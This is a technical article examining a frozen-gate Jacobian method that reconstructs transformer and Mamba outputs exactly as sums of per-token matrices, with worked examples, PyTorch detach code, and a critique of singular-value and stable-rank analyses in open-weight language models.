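A transformer's ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce its output, although a bias-free denoiser's does. Differentiating the transformer with its gates frozen does reproduce the output because each step has the form $A(x)\,x$ in Golden's notation, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. Fixing $A(x)$ at its value for a particular input leaves the output for that input unchanged.

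### The frozen form of each step

An asterisk marks every value computed in a single run of the network on the chosen input. In the frozen version of a step, the starred values are fixed and only the unstarred vector can vary.

With its denominator fixed at $r^* = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i^*)^2 + \epsilon}$, RMSNorm becomes

$$\text{RMSNorm}_{\text{frozen}}(x) = \frac{1}{r^*}\,\text{diag}(g)\,x .$$

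For $x^* = (3, 4)$, with gains of 1 and a negligible $\epsilon$, the root mean square $r^*$ is $\sqrt{12.5} \approx 3.54$, so the frozen matrix is about 0.283 times the identity. It maps $(3, 4)$ to about $(0.849, 1.131)$, exactly as RMSNorm does. Holding the scale constant also works for LayerNorm, because its centering is already linear.

Swish becomes $\text{sigmoid}(\beta z^*)\,z$ and GELU becomes $\Phi(z^*)\,z$. Gemma 3 uses an approximate GELU, for which Golden gives the formula

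$$\text{GELU}(z) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,z\,\Big(1 + \tanh\!\big[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(z + \gamma z^3)\big]\Big)$$

with $\gamma = 0.44715$. This looks like a misprint for 0.044715. At $z = 1$ the smaller constant gives a gate of 0.8412, close to the exact $\Phi(1) = 0.8413$, while the larger one gives 0.910. The approximation does no harm to the reconstruction, because the frozen gate is whatever number the network actually used.

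SwiGLU multiplies two different functions of the input, and the frozen version fixes one of them:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{frozen}}(x) = W_2\,\text{diag}\big(\text{Swish}(Wx^*)\big)\,V x .$$

Golden's October 2025 text works through Swish and mentions only that a similar procedure applies to SwiGLU, without making clear which factor he freezes. The caption of his network diagram settles this, since it describes detaching "the gating term" to form a linear path, and by the usual convention that term is the whole of $\text{Swish}(Wx)$. Consider a single SwiGLU unit with gate input $a = 1$ and linear input $b = 2$. Since $\text{Swish}(1) = 0.731$, its output is 1.46. With $\text{Swish}(Wx)$ frozen, the unit multiplies its linear input by 0.731 and returns the same 1.46. Copying the Swish step literally would instead freeze only the sigmoid inside $\text{Swish}(Wx)$ and leave $Wx$ free to vary. The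 unit would then compute $0.731\,ab$, which is still a product of two variables, and its derivatives times its inputs would add up to 2.92, twice the output.

*LibraGrad* (2024), which describes a method for tracing a vision transformer's predictions back to its input, halves the gradient of each SwiGLU branch. Combining this with a frozen sigmoid also gives 1.46, so the correct total alone does not show which factor to freeze.

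In attention, fixing the weights removes the queries and keys from the formula:

$$h_i = \sum_j \Big(\sum_{\text{heads}} A^*_{ij}\, W_O W_V\Big)\, x_j .$$

What remains is one matrix for each pair of positions.

### From single steps to the whole network

Let $h_t$ be the residual stream at position $t$, and $x_s$ the embedding of the token at position $s$. The claim is that at every depth

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} M_{ts}\, x_s ,$$

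where the matrices $M_{ts}$ contain only the network's weights and its frozen gates. The proof is by induction on depth.

Before the first layer, $h_t = x_t$. So $M_{ts}$ is the identity when $s = t$ and zero otherwise.

Suppose the claim holds just before an attention layer. The layer normalizes each position with a frozen matrix $D_j$, multiplies by $B_{tj} = \sum_{\text{heads}} A^*_{tj} W_O W_V$, and adds the result to the stream. Substituting the sum for each $h_j$ gives the same form again, with new matrices

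$$M'_{ts} = M_{ts} + \sum_{j \le t} B_{tj}\, D_j\, M_{js} .$$

The first term comes from the residual connection, which simply carries the old matrix forward. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. With $G_t$ for its frozen gates and $D'_t$ for its normalization, it gives

$$M''_{ts} = \big(I + W_2\, G_t\, V D'_t\big)\, M'_{ts} .$$

So the claim survives every layer. Models of this kind normalize the last position $T$ once more before computing scores, with a frozen matrix $D_{\text{final}}$. Setting $J_i = D_{\text{final}} M_{Ti}$, the output embedding is

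$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i .$$

Each step of this argument is an equality for the chosen input, with no Taylor expansion or discarded remainder. The only discrepancy is rounding error, because the computer multiplies the same numbers in a different order. Golden measures a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in double precision.

The frozen network is linear in $x_1, \dots, x_T$, so its partial derivatives with respect to $x_i$ are the entries of $J_i$. This is why differentiation, which ordinarily describes small changes, can recover the whole output here.

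In a forum comment, Golden describes the overall transform as the matrix product of each layer's set of detached Jacobians. By the formulas above, this is an ordinary matrix product for a single token. For several tokens, each layer's Jacobians form a large block matrix, with one block per pair of positions, and the $J_i$ are the last row of blocks in the product.

A toy network small enough to check by hand takes two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. It has one attention head and one Swish MLP, with every weight equal to 1. It has no normalization, because RMSNorm would reduce a single number to its sign. At the second position the attention scores are 2 and 4, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.119 and 0.881. The head outputs $0.119 \cdot 1 + 0.881 \cdot 2 = 1.881$, which raises the residual stream from 2 to 3.881. The Swish gate for 3.881 is 0.980,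 so the MLP adds 3.802, and the final value is 7.683.

With the gates frozen, the stream after attention is $0.119\,x_1 + 1.881\,x_2$. The MLP and its residual connection multiply this by 1.980. The two "matrices" are therefore $J_1 = 0.2360$ and $J_2 = 3.7236$. Applying them to $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$ gives $0.2360 \cdot 1 + 3.7236 \cdot 2 = 7.683$ again. The first token contributes 0.236 to the output and the second 7.447.

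### The detach operation

Nobody has to multiply these matrices out by hand. PyTorch, the software library that Golden uses, records each operation during the forward pass, then goes backward through the record and applies the chain rule. Its `detach()` command returns the same numbers without their recorded history, so the backward pass treats them as constants. Three small changes are enough for a Llama-style model:

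```python
def rmsnorm(x):
    r = (x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt()
    return gain * x / r.detach()

def swiglu_mlp(x):
    gate = silu(W(x))
    return W2(gate.detach() * V(x))

def attention_head(x):
    A = softmax(scores(x), dim=-1)
    return W_O(A.detach() @ W_V(x))
```

The forward pass is unchanged because `detach()` does no arithmetic. The network still computes $r$, the gate and $A$ from the input, and still multiplies by them. Only the derivative differs. For a gate $G(x)$ that multiplies a signal $x$, both single numbers, the product rule gives

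$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[G(x)\,x\big] = G(x) + G'(x)\,x ,$$

and detaching the gate deletes the second term. Asking PyTorch for the Jacobian of the altered code then returns the frozen-gate map.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues detached the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators in the same way before Golden did, in *XAI for Transformers* (2022). They computed each input feature's share of a prediction as the gradient times the input, and they wanted the shares to add up to the predicted score. They credit earlier work on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with the same treatment of gates. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) points out that GELU also stops the shares from adding up and needs its own rule. *LibraGrad* proves that the shares add up in any transformer once attention, activations, self-gating and LayerNorm all have such rules. Ali and colleagues needed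 only the gradient of one score at a time, whereas Golden kept the full matrices for every entry of the output embedding, which can then be analyzed with singular value decomposition.

### Where the ordinary Jacobian goes wrong

The term that detaching deletes is the whole difference between the two reconstructions, and its size depends on the component. For RMSNorm with unit gains, the ordinary Jacobian is

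$$J(x) = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^T}{\|x\|^2}\right) \qquad (\epsilon \to 0).$$

At $(3, 4)$, the full Jacobian of RMSNorm has rows $(0.181, -0.136)$ and $(-0.136, 0.102)$. Multiplying it by $(3, 4)$ gives $(0, 0)$, because the term that freezing deletes cancels the frozen one. Ali and colleagues keep $\epsilon$ in their calculation for LayerNorm and find that the sum of the shares before the layer is $\epsilon / (\epsilon + \text{Var}[x])$ times the sum after it. They call this a "relevance collapse".

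For a SwiGLU unit with gate input 1 and linear input 2, the derivative with respect to the gate input is $\text{Swish}'(1) \cdot 2 = 1.855$, and the derivative with respect to the linear input is 0.731. Multiplying each derivative by its input and adding the results gives $1.855 + 1.462 = 3.32$, more than twice the true output of 1.46.

The error in attention has a neat form. If every input vector grows by a factor $c$, each score grows by $c^2$, because it is a product of a query and a key. Differentiating the softmax with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives, for a head that averages vectors $v_j$ with weights $p_j$ and scores $q_j$,

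$$J(x)\,x = \sum_j p_j v_j + 2\,\text{Cov}_p(q, v) .$$

The covariance is computed with the attention weights as probabilities. The extra term is zero only if the scores and the vectors are uncorrelated under these probabilities, which is unlikely because both depend on the same inputs. Ali and colleagues derive this term for centered inputs.

| Step | Input | True output | Frozen-gate map times input | Ordinary Jacobian times input |
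|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | (3, 4) | (0.849, 1.131) | (0.849, 1.131) | (0, 0) |
| Swish | 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 2.18 |
| GELU | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| SwiGLU unit | gate 1, linear 2 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 3.32 |
| Attention head in the toy network | 1 and 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.30 |
| Whole toy network | 1 and 2 | 7.68 | 7.68 | 8.85 |

The final normalization prevents these errors from averaging out in a full model. Multiplying any vector from the earlier layers by the RMSNorm Jacobian above removes its component along $x$, the vector being normalized. The true output (before the learned gains) lies entirely along $x$. Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$ and the gains, the ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction is therefore perpendicular to the output it should match. Golden's plots for Qwen 3 14B are consistent with this. The frozen-gate reconstruction falls on the identity line, and the ordinary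 one is far from it.

### Biases on the linear path and inside the gates

The proof assumed that no layer adds a constant, but the reconstruction stays exact if the constant affects the output only by changing the value of a gate. Suppose that the SwiGLU unit's gate input of 1 consists of 0.4 from the token embeddings and a bias of 0.6. The gate is still 0.731, so freezing it still gives a reconstruction of 1.46. The same holds for biases in the queries and keys, and for the $\epsilon$ in a normalization denominator.

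Now suppose instead that the linear input of 2 consists of 1.5 from the embeddings and a bias of 0.5. The frozen-gate map gives $0.731 \cdot 1.5 = 1.10$, and 0.37 is missing. The full equation therefore includes a net bias $b^*$, as it did for denoisers with additive constants:

$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i + b^* .$$

Adding $b^*$ restores equality, but it belongs to no token.

In an MLP with a plain activation function, the bias $b_1$ helps determine the gate $\Phi(z^*)$ and is also part of the signal $z = W_1 x + b_1$ that the gate multiplies. LayerNorm's learned shift and any bias in the value matrix are also on the linear path. Ali and colleagues found that their shares tracked the output score closely but not perfectly on a sentiment classifier and a digit classifier, and they attribute the remaining gaps to biases in linear layers. Without detaching, the shares on the digit task were almost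 anticorrelated with the score. Golden's method avoids the problem by using model families without biases in their linear layers.

### Position

Llama, Gemma and Qwen encode word order with rotary position embeddings. Before computing the attention scores, the network rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the score between positions $m$ and $n$ uses

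$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q^T R_{n-m}\, k ,$$

which depends on the distance between the two positions. The network does not rotate the values. Position therefore enters the computation only through the attention weights, and freezing those weights freezes it too. Some models also normalize their queries and keys, and that step is likewise inside the softmax and needs no separate rule.

The later gates also depend on word order, but only because the network computes them from a stream that the attention weights have already changed. The reconstruction therefore has no separate term for position. If a word occurs twice in a prompt, both occurrences have the same embedding $x_i$ but different matrices $J_i$. Golden describes positional and semantic information as "entangled" in the matrices.

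The older alternative, a learned position vector added to each token's embedding, is on the linear path. It counts as part of the token's contribution if $x_i$ is the sum of the two vectors, and as a constant if $x_i$ is the token's embedding alone.

### Pointwise instead of local

A small step away from the input shows why "pointwise", Golden's word in October 2025, is more accurate than the "locally linear" of his May version. Write $J$ for the ordinary Jacobian and $J^+$ for the frozen-gate map, each with the matrices for all tokens side by side. Since $J^+ x^* = f(x^*)$, a small step $\delta$ away from $x^*$ gives

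$$f(x^* + \delta) - J^+(x^* + \delta) = (J - J^+)\,\delta + \text{terms of order } \|\delta\|^2 .$$

For a bias-free ReLU network, $J = J^+$, so the error is zero until a gate flips. In a transformer the two matrices differ, and the error grows in proportion to the step size, even for very small steps.

In the toy network, $J^+$ is $(0.236, 3.724)$ and $J$ is $(-0.187, 4.516)$. Raising $x_2$ from 2 to 2.1 increases the true output by 0.451, but the frozen-gate map predicts an increase of 0.372. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the true output by 0.017, but the frozen-gate map predicts an increase of 0.024. A larger $x_1$ increases the first token's value in the weighted average, but it also moves attention weight to the first token from the second, which has a larger value. The frozen-gate map includes only the first effect. It correctly gives the first token a positive contribution, even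 though the output's sensitivity to that token is negative.

The softmax, the sigmoid and the inverse root mean square are continuous functions, so a small enough step from the input changes the matrices only slightly. How quickly they change depends on the weights and would have to be measured for each model. The formulas alone therefore don't justify Golden's claim that a short distance away the map will be "extremely different because the manifold is highly curved".

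He also argues that neighborhoods matter less for language models, because real inputs are token embeddings and never the points between them. This is a fair reply to the complaint that nobody can feed the model a slightly different embedding for "bridge". But people who study language models often want to know what happens when one word replaces another. The new word has a different embedding, which produces new gates and new matrices, so the old matrices don't predict the result.

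### Gated recurrent and state-space models

Freezing gates also works for language models that have no attention layers. Mamba, a state-space model, reads the sequence one token at a time and keeps a running state. For a single channel with a single state variable, the update is

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t\, h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, h_t ,$$

where the network computes $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ from the input. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) interprets $\bar{A}_t$ as a forget gate, which controls how much of the old state survives, and the step size inside $\bar{B}_t$ as an input gate. Substituting the update into itself repeatedly, as *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) does for the newer Mamba-2, turns the recurrence into a weighted sum over all earlier tokens:

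$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \hat{\alpha}_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \hat{\alpha}_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k\Big) \bar{B}_j .$$

If $\bar{B}$ and $C$ are 1 throughout, $\bar{A}_2 = 0.5$ and $\bar{A}_3 = 0.8$, the third output is $0.4\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2 + x_3$. These weights work like attention weights, although they need not add up to one. In earlier state-space layers, $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ were the same for every input, so those layers were linear without any freezing.

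*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) introduced this reading, with a separate matrix of weights for each channel. A small Mamba vision model has 384 channels, while a transformer of similar size has 3 attention heads, so the Mamba model has far more matrices to inspect.

A Mamba layer contains more than the recurrence. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, include the rest with the rules that work for transformers. A short convolution along the sequence is already linear, so they write it as a fixed matrix $M$. The SiLU activation (Swish with $\beta = 1$) becomes a diagonal matrix $Z$ of sigmoid values, and a separate branch that multiplies the result, as in SwiGLU, becomes a diagonal matrix $W'$. For one channel over the whole sequence,

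$$y = W'\,\hat{\alpha}\, Z M\, x .$$

Mamba-2 adds a normalization step, which contributes one more diagonal matrix. The same approach gives matrices for Griffin and RWKV, two other recurrent designs.

Zimerman and colleagues leave out biases and the linear layers that don't mix tokens, so their matrices reproduce a simplified layer, not the whole network. The linear layers would be easy to restore, and the induction above would then apply with $\hat{\alpha}$ in place of the attention weights.

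They judged their matrices by how well they located the main object in a photograph. With every component included, the matrices classified 79.6 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 72.4 percent for the recurrence alone. Leaving out only the SiLU factor made almost no difference (79.3 percent), although the product then no longer equals what the layer computes. Leaving out only the convolution gave 70.0 percent, which is worse than the recurrence alone, even though that product included more of the layer.

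## Reconstruction error, singular values and decoded tokens in open-weight language models

The proof that frozen gates reproduce the output holds for any transformer without biases on its linear path, whatever its weights. Golden checked it numerically on open-weight language models, then tried to learn from the matrices how those models arrive at a prediction. The findings from the matrices can't be known in advance, as the result of the numerical check can, so their value depends much more on which alternative explanations he ruled out.

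### The error at three levels of precision

The main experiments use Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 in several sizes, up to Qwen 3 14B (about 14 billion weights). Golden adds Phi 4 Mini, Ministral 8B, OLMo 2 7B and a version of Qwen 3 8B that DeepSeek trained further. In May 2025, Golden had tested models as large as Llama 3.3 70B, with each weight compressed to about four bits. Compression changes the weights, but the proof still applies to the compressed model.

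His standard prompt is "The bridge out of Marin is the". Marin is the county across the Golden Gate Bridge from San Francisco. He compares the frozen-gate reconstruction with the model's true output embedding entry by entry.

Computers store numbers with limited precision. The gap between 1 and the next larger number they can store, called machine epsilon, gives the scale of the rounding error to expect.

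| Precision | Machine epsilon | Relative error of the reconstruction | Error divided by machine epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | $9.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | about $10^{-3}$ | about 1 |
| 32 bits | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-6}$ | about 8 |
| 64 bits | $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ | about $10^{-14}$ | about 45 |

The first two errors come from the May version, where Golden divided the standard deviation of the error by that of the output. The third comes from October, when he divided the length of the error vector by the length of the output vector. In October he also checked that all entries agreed within a tolerance of $10^{-13}$. (He describes this tolerance as about 50 times machine epsilon. It is about 450 times, and the factor of 50 fits the smaller error in the table.)

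The error shrinks with machine epsilon over twelve orders of magnitude. A forgotten bias or an unfrozen gate would have produced an error of the same size at every precision, so the 64-bit run practically rules out such mistakes. The May version called the reconstruction "nearly exact" because of rounding error.

The check therefore shows that Golden's code freezes the factors the algebra requires. It doesn't measure what the model has learned, because a Llama with random weights would pass with about the same error.

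### Time and memory

One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output entry with respect to every input token, and these form one row of each token's matrix. For a model with vectors of 3,072 entries, computing all the matrices therefore takes 3,072 backward passes, regardless of prompt length. Golden reports that this took about 10 seconds for an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B at 32-bit precision, on a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

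For Qwen 3 14B he reports 20 seconds at 64-bit precision on a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. But 14 billion weights at eight bytes each take up 112 gigabytes, so either part of the model was stored elsewhere or it ran at a lower precision. He doesn't say which.

In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 9.4 million entries and takes up 38 megabytes at 32 bits per entry, or 75 at 64 bits. Describing the prediction of one token takes one matrix per input token. At 32 bits, that is about 300 megabytes for an eight-token prompt and would be about 15 gigabytes for a 400-token prompt.

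Software can find the singular values and vectors without forming the matrix $J$. Since the frozen network is linear, multiplying $J$ by any vector $v$ takes roughly the time of one pass through the network. A backward pass multiplies $J^T$ by any vector $u$. Applying both in turn, $v \to Jv \to J^T J v$, multiplies the part of $v$ along each right singular vector by the square of its singular value. After a few rounds, the direction with the largest singular value dominates. The Lanczos method keeps and combines the intermediate vectors, so it converges faster and yields several singular vectors instead of one.

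Golden implemented this for Gemma 3 4B and computed the top 16 singular vectors for prompts of up to 100 tokens. With 80 gigabytes of memory, he could handle more than 400 tokens, but with only one singular vector per token. For a width of 3,072, storing the top 16 directions requires about 98,000 numbers per token, roughly a hundredth of the full matrix.

What this gives up is exactness. If the method keeps $k$ directions, the missing part of a token's contribution is

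$$\Big\| \sum_{i>k} s_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i \Big\| \le s_{k+1}\,\|x\| .$$

Golden writes that the method makes the reconstruction less precise but doesn't report by how much. The bound $s_{k+1}\|x\|$ alone doesn't determine the loss of precision, because it can be small relative to the largest possible output, $s_1\|x\|$, and still be large relative to the matrix's actual output for this token.

### From vectors to words

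Each row of a token's matrix holds the weights that map the token's embedding to one entry of the output embedding. For each of the longest rows, Golden looked up the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. For Llama 3.2 3B, where the most likely next token was "most", these lookups returned words from the prompt, including "bridge", "Marin" and "is". He converted the longest columns to words with the model's unembedding matrix and got plausible next words, such as "most" and "first".

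Singular vectors are a better summary than single rows and columns because they don't depend on the coordinate axes in which the model stores its vectors. Golden translates the right singular vectors into input tokens and the left ones into output tokens, using the same two lookups. In Llama 3.2 3B, the left vectors again gave "most" and "first". The right ones gave variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and others he describes as not clearly related to the prompt. The left and right singular vectors nearly coincide in a denoiser but differ substantially here, as one would expect when the input is an earlier word and the output is the next one.

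Both lookups return a list of tokens for any vector, even a random one, because some token is always the nearest. The lists are evidence only to the extent that they are more coherent or relevant than would be expected by chance. The singular value decomposition also doesn't determine the sign of $u_i$, since negating both $u_i$ and $v_i$ gives the same matrix. The sign affects the list because the tokens that score highest for $-u_i$ are those that score lowest for $u_i$. The natural choice is the sign that makes $v_i \cdot x$ positive, so that the term adds $u_i$ to the output instead of subtracting it. Golden doesn't discuss how he chose the sign.

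A second complication is that the output embedding itself decodes to the prediction. If one direction supplies nearly all of that embedding, $u_1$ points almost the same way, and the unembedding matrix turns it into the model's most likely next words. When the model is about to predict "most", finding "most" at the top of the list for $u_1$ is then a consequence of the exact reconstruction, and the model's ordinary predictions would give the same list. The lists are informative where they differ from those predictions, or where they show which input token a candidate word comes from.

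### The depth at which words become readable

The frozen-gate method also works partway through the network. For instance, stopping after layer 10 gives matrices that map the input embeddings to the residual stream at that depth, and the same lookup translates their left singular vectors into tokens. Golden lists these tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, which predicted "Golden" as the next word. The table below gives the first few tokens for the singular vector with the largest singular value in two of the prompt's matrices, one for the start marker that Llama places before every text and one for the word "bridge".

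| Layer | Start marker | "bridge" |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | coli, gnu, ovny, elin | akra, izik, esteem, critical |
| 15 | wil, i, Mage, gnu | bridge, bridges, Bridge, Bridges |
| 18 | bridge, en, i, yre | bridge, Bridge, bridges, Bridges |
| 19 | bridge, SF, exit, San | bridge, Bridge, bridges, Bridges |
| 23 | toll, San, bridge, exit | toll, bridge, bridges, Bridge |
| 29 | only, Richmond, final, last | tol, last, final, Golden |

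The early layers give fragments of words and code. The matrix for "bridge" becomes readable around layer 15 and the one for the start marker around layer 18, where the first recognizable word is "bridge" as well. Since the start marker is the same in every prompt, that word must have reached its matrix through the gates. From layer 19 the lists include places around San Francisco Bay. (Richmond is at the other end of a second toll bridge out of Marin.)

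The unreadable lists serve as a partial control. They show that the lookup doesn't turn every vector into sensible English, so the coherence of the later lists isn't an artifact of the lookup alone. The early layers may still be doing something meaningful, because the unembedding matrix is suited to the final layer's output and an early layer may store information in directions that this matrix doesn't map to sensible tokens.

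Golden compares the appearance of words to a phase change. In this table, it takes about three layers and happens at different depths for different tokens. He also reports different depths for other models. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the word "only" appears in the top singular vector at layer 19. In Qwen 3, he says concepts emerge clearly at about layer 25, and "only", the word the model predicted, becomes prominent later. The lists for Gemma 3 4B include common English words such as "only" and "the" as early as layer 13, and "bridge" at about layer 15.

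Golden heads the Qwen table "Qwen 3 14B" in October, but the same entries appear in the May version under "Qwen 3 8B". One of the labels must be wrong, so the figure of layer 25 could belong to either model.

In the Gemma table, the leading direction differs from the model's prediction, "Golden". At layer 31, the last one in the table, the top singular vector for the start marker decodes to "most", "only" and "one" first, with "Golden" further down the list. The vector for "The" gives a similar order. The leading directions represent a group of plausible continuations, and the choice among them depends on smaller directions, other tokens or the remaining layers. The top singular vector therefore doesn't explain why Gemma predicted "Golden" rather than "most".

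To track the change in Llama 3.2 3B, Golden projected the top two singular vectors at each layer onto the top two at the last layer. The projections stayed close to zero for the first 10 layers and moved toward the final directions from layer 11. This measure doesn't depend on decoding the vectors into tokens, so it shows the change about eight layers earlier than the word lists do.

### Stable ranks near 1

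Golden calls the subspaces in which these models operate "extremely low-dimensional". As evidence, he computed the stable rank of the matrix for every token in 100 short phrases, such as "Will break" and "The fresh bread smelled", using Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. The first token's stable rank averaged 1.06 in Llama and 1.01 in Qwen. For later tokens, Qwen's values were higher than Llama's.

A stable rank of 1.01 means that the squared singular values after the first add up to one percent of the first one squared. If a single direction accounted for that one percent, its singular value would be a tenth of the largest. For a stable rank of 1.06, it would be about a quarter.

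The two models aren't quite comparable because the first token in every Llama 3.2 3B prompt is the same start marker, while Qwen 3 4B has no start marker and its first token is a real word. Golden notes with surprise that Llama's start marker has a lower stable rank than the first word after it. In each model he plots, the first token also has the largest singular values, which he attributes to the matrices mixing position and meaning.

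### Large singular values and large contributions

A token's contribution is the sum of the terms $s_i (v_i \cdot x)\, u_i$, but the stable rank ignores the factor $v_i \cdot x$. It describes what the matrix would do to an average input. If $x$ pointed in a random direction, every $v_i \cdot x$ would have the same expected square, and the top term's share of the expected squared length of the output would be

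$$\frac{s_1^2}{\sum_i s_i^2} = \frac{1}{R},$$

or 99 percent for a stable rank of 1.01 and 94 percent for 1.06.

Training shaped both the token embeddings and the matrices that act on them, so an embedding is not a random direction. For example, a matrix whose only nonzero singular values are 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01. If an embedding has a component of 0.05 along the first right singular vector and 1 along the second, the first direction contributes 0.5 to the output and the second contributes 1. A summary that kept only the top direction would miss the larger part of the output.

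How likely this is depends on how the small singular values are distributed. If the remaining one percent is spread evenly over the other 3,071 directions, each has a singular value of about 0.002 times the largest. Together they could match the top direction only if the cosine between the embedding and $v_1$ were about 0.002, roughly a tenth of what is typical for two random vectors in 3,072 dimensions. If one direction holds the whole one percent, it can match the top direction when the embedding is ten times better aligned with it than with $v_1$, which could easily happen for a word with a specific meaning. So at ranks this low, the top direction probably carries most of a token's contribution in many cases, but this is an untested guess.

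Anyone who has the singular vectors can compute $s_i (v_i \cdot x)$ for each direction with a single dot product and sort the terms by size. Golden plots the singular values but reports neither these products nor the error of a reconstruction from the top few directions. Without at least one of these measurements, the spectra don't support his statement that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire forward computation.

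The same gap exists between tokens. The start marker's matrix may have the largest singular values in the prompt, but its contribution also depends on its embedding, and one token's contribution can cancel another's. A simple measure is the part of each contribution that lies along the output embedding $y$:

$$c_i = \frac{(J_i x_i)\cdot y}{\|y\|^2}, \qquad \sum_i c_i = 1 .$$

The shares add up to one because the contributions add up to $y$, although some of them can be negative or greater than one.

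This matters for one of the uses Golden proposed in May, examining the large singular vectors for bias, misinformation or toxic content. Such an audit would miss a harmful continuation produced through a direction with a modest singular value and a well-aligned embedding.

### Long products of matrices and rank one

Golden also computed stable ranks layer by layer for Llama 3.2 3B. For a prompt of one token, the matrix for the network up to layer $k$ is the product of the matrices of the individual layers,

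$$W_{0 \to k} = W_k W_{k-1} \cdots W_0 ,$$

and longer prompts add terms that connect the tokens. The stable rank of this cumulative matrix fell steadily with depth. The cumulative maps to the outputs of the attention and MLP parts behaved the same way, apart from a slight rise at layer 3. The stable rank of the individual layers $W_k$, in contrast, had a large peak near the end of the network.

One interpretation is that the model gradually narrows the computation to a few meaningful dimensions. But long products of matrices tend to become dominated by one direction for reasons that have nothing to do with language. Suppose each of 28 layers stretches one fixed direction by a factor of 1.25 and leaves the other 3,071 unchanged. A single layer has a stable rank of

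$$1 + \frac{3071}{1.25^2} \approx 1{,}966 .$$

In the product, the favored direction has grown by $1.25^{28} \approx 517$ and the others still have singular value 1, so the stable rank is

$$1 + \frac{3071}{1.25^{56}} \approx 1.01 .$$

Every layer in this example preserves almost all of its input, but a small preference repeated at each layer is enough to give the product the stable rank that Golden found for Qwen's first token. Individual layers can therefore have high rank while their product has low rank, as in Golden's plots.

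The example assumes that all layers favor the same direction. Without that assumption the effect is weaker. For a product of $L$ independent square matrices with Gaussian random entries and a large width $n$, the theory of random matrices gives a stable rank of about

$$R \approx n\,\frac{L^L}{(L+1)^{L+1}} .$$

With $n = 3{,}072$, the stable rank is 768 for one matrix and about 40 for a product of 28. Depth alone shrinks it by a factor of almost twenty, but 40 is still far from 1. A transformer's layers are not independent Gaussian matrices, though. The residual connection makes each layer the identity plus a correction, which could help a favored direction survive from one layer to the next. So the steady fall in Golden's plots is roughly what to expect from any deep network, while values as low as 1.01 suggest some further structure, which could come from training or from the architecture.

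In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf studied methods for explaining image classifiers. They proved that, under mild conditions, a converging product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. They also found that the explanations from many of these methods hardly depended on the parameters of the later layers. The proof doesn't apply directly to the frozen-gate matrices, which contain negative numbers, but the concern still does. When one direction dominates a long product, its right singular vector depends mostly on the first few matrices and its left singular vector mostly on the last few. Word lists made from the left vectors might therefore describe the last layers much better than the computation that came before them.

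Two controls would separate the explanations. Computing the same spectra for a Llama with random weights would show how much of the low rank comes from the architecture and depth. Shuffling the words of the prompt would show whether the low rank and the decoded words depend on a meaningful sentence. Golden reports neither. The first would take little work, since the code for the trained model would run unchanged on the random one. If the random model also had stable ranks near 1, the "extremely low-dimensional subspaces" would be a general property of transformers, not evidence of learned structure.

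The rank-one tendency predicts a dominant direction, but it doesn't explain why that direction decodes to readable words such as "toll" or "Oakland".

### Llama and Qwen compared on 100 phrases

Golden used the 100 phrases to compare how Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B make predictions. He looked at the tokens decoded from the top three left singular vectors, found four patterns, and counted the phrases that fit each.

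| Pattern | Phrases out of 100 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The first vector of both models gives common next words | 21 | "To see": the, a, this (Qwen); the, a, and (Llama) |
| Llama's secondary vectors are more abstract than Qwen's | 14 | "Will break": confidentiality, independence (Llama); ties, neck, dance (Qwen) |
| Qwen's secondary vectors contain related words in other languages | 38 | "The fast car": Chinese words for speed, motion and chasing |
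| One of Qwen's secondary vectors consists mostly of word fragments | 33 | "While walking": ection, ing, eer |

The counts add up to 106, so the categories overlap. "To begin", for instance, is in three of them.

Golden gives no procedure for the sorting, and the lists suggest that it was informal. He illustrates the first pattern with "To complete" and "The final result", but neither is among the 21 phrases he lists for it. He illustrates the second with "To imagine", which is missing from its list of 14. He also claims more than the counts support. He describes non-English tokens in "nearly every example", but his count is 38, and he says that Llama "consistently" shows a more abstract style, but his count is 14. Perhaps he counted only the clearest cases, but then the counts can't measure how common each pattern is.

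Some of the examples are debatable. For "Could drive", Llama's words include "distracted", "fleets" and "uninsured", and Qwen's include "drunk" and "uphill". It's hard to see what makes Llama's more abstract. For "The solution", Llama gives the mathematical terms "vector", "lattice" and "eigen", but Qwen's "set" and "definition" could also come from mathematics. A fair test would hide the model names from the judges and measure how often they agree.

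The first pattern is expected, because any competent model of English gives "the" and "a" a high probability after "To see", and a direction that supplies most of the output embedding has to decode to the likely next words. Golden interprets the pattern as a shared hierarchical strategy, in which the first direction provides grammatical structure and later ones add meaning. The pattern would also appear if the two models only made similar predictions about the next word.

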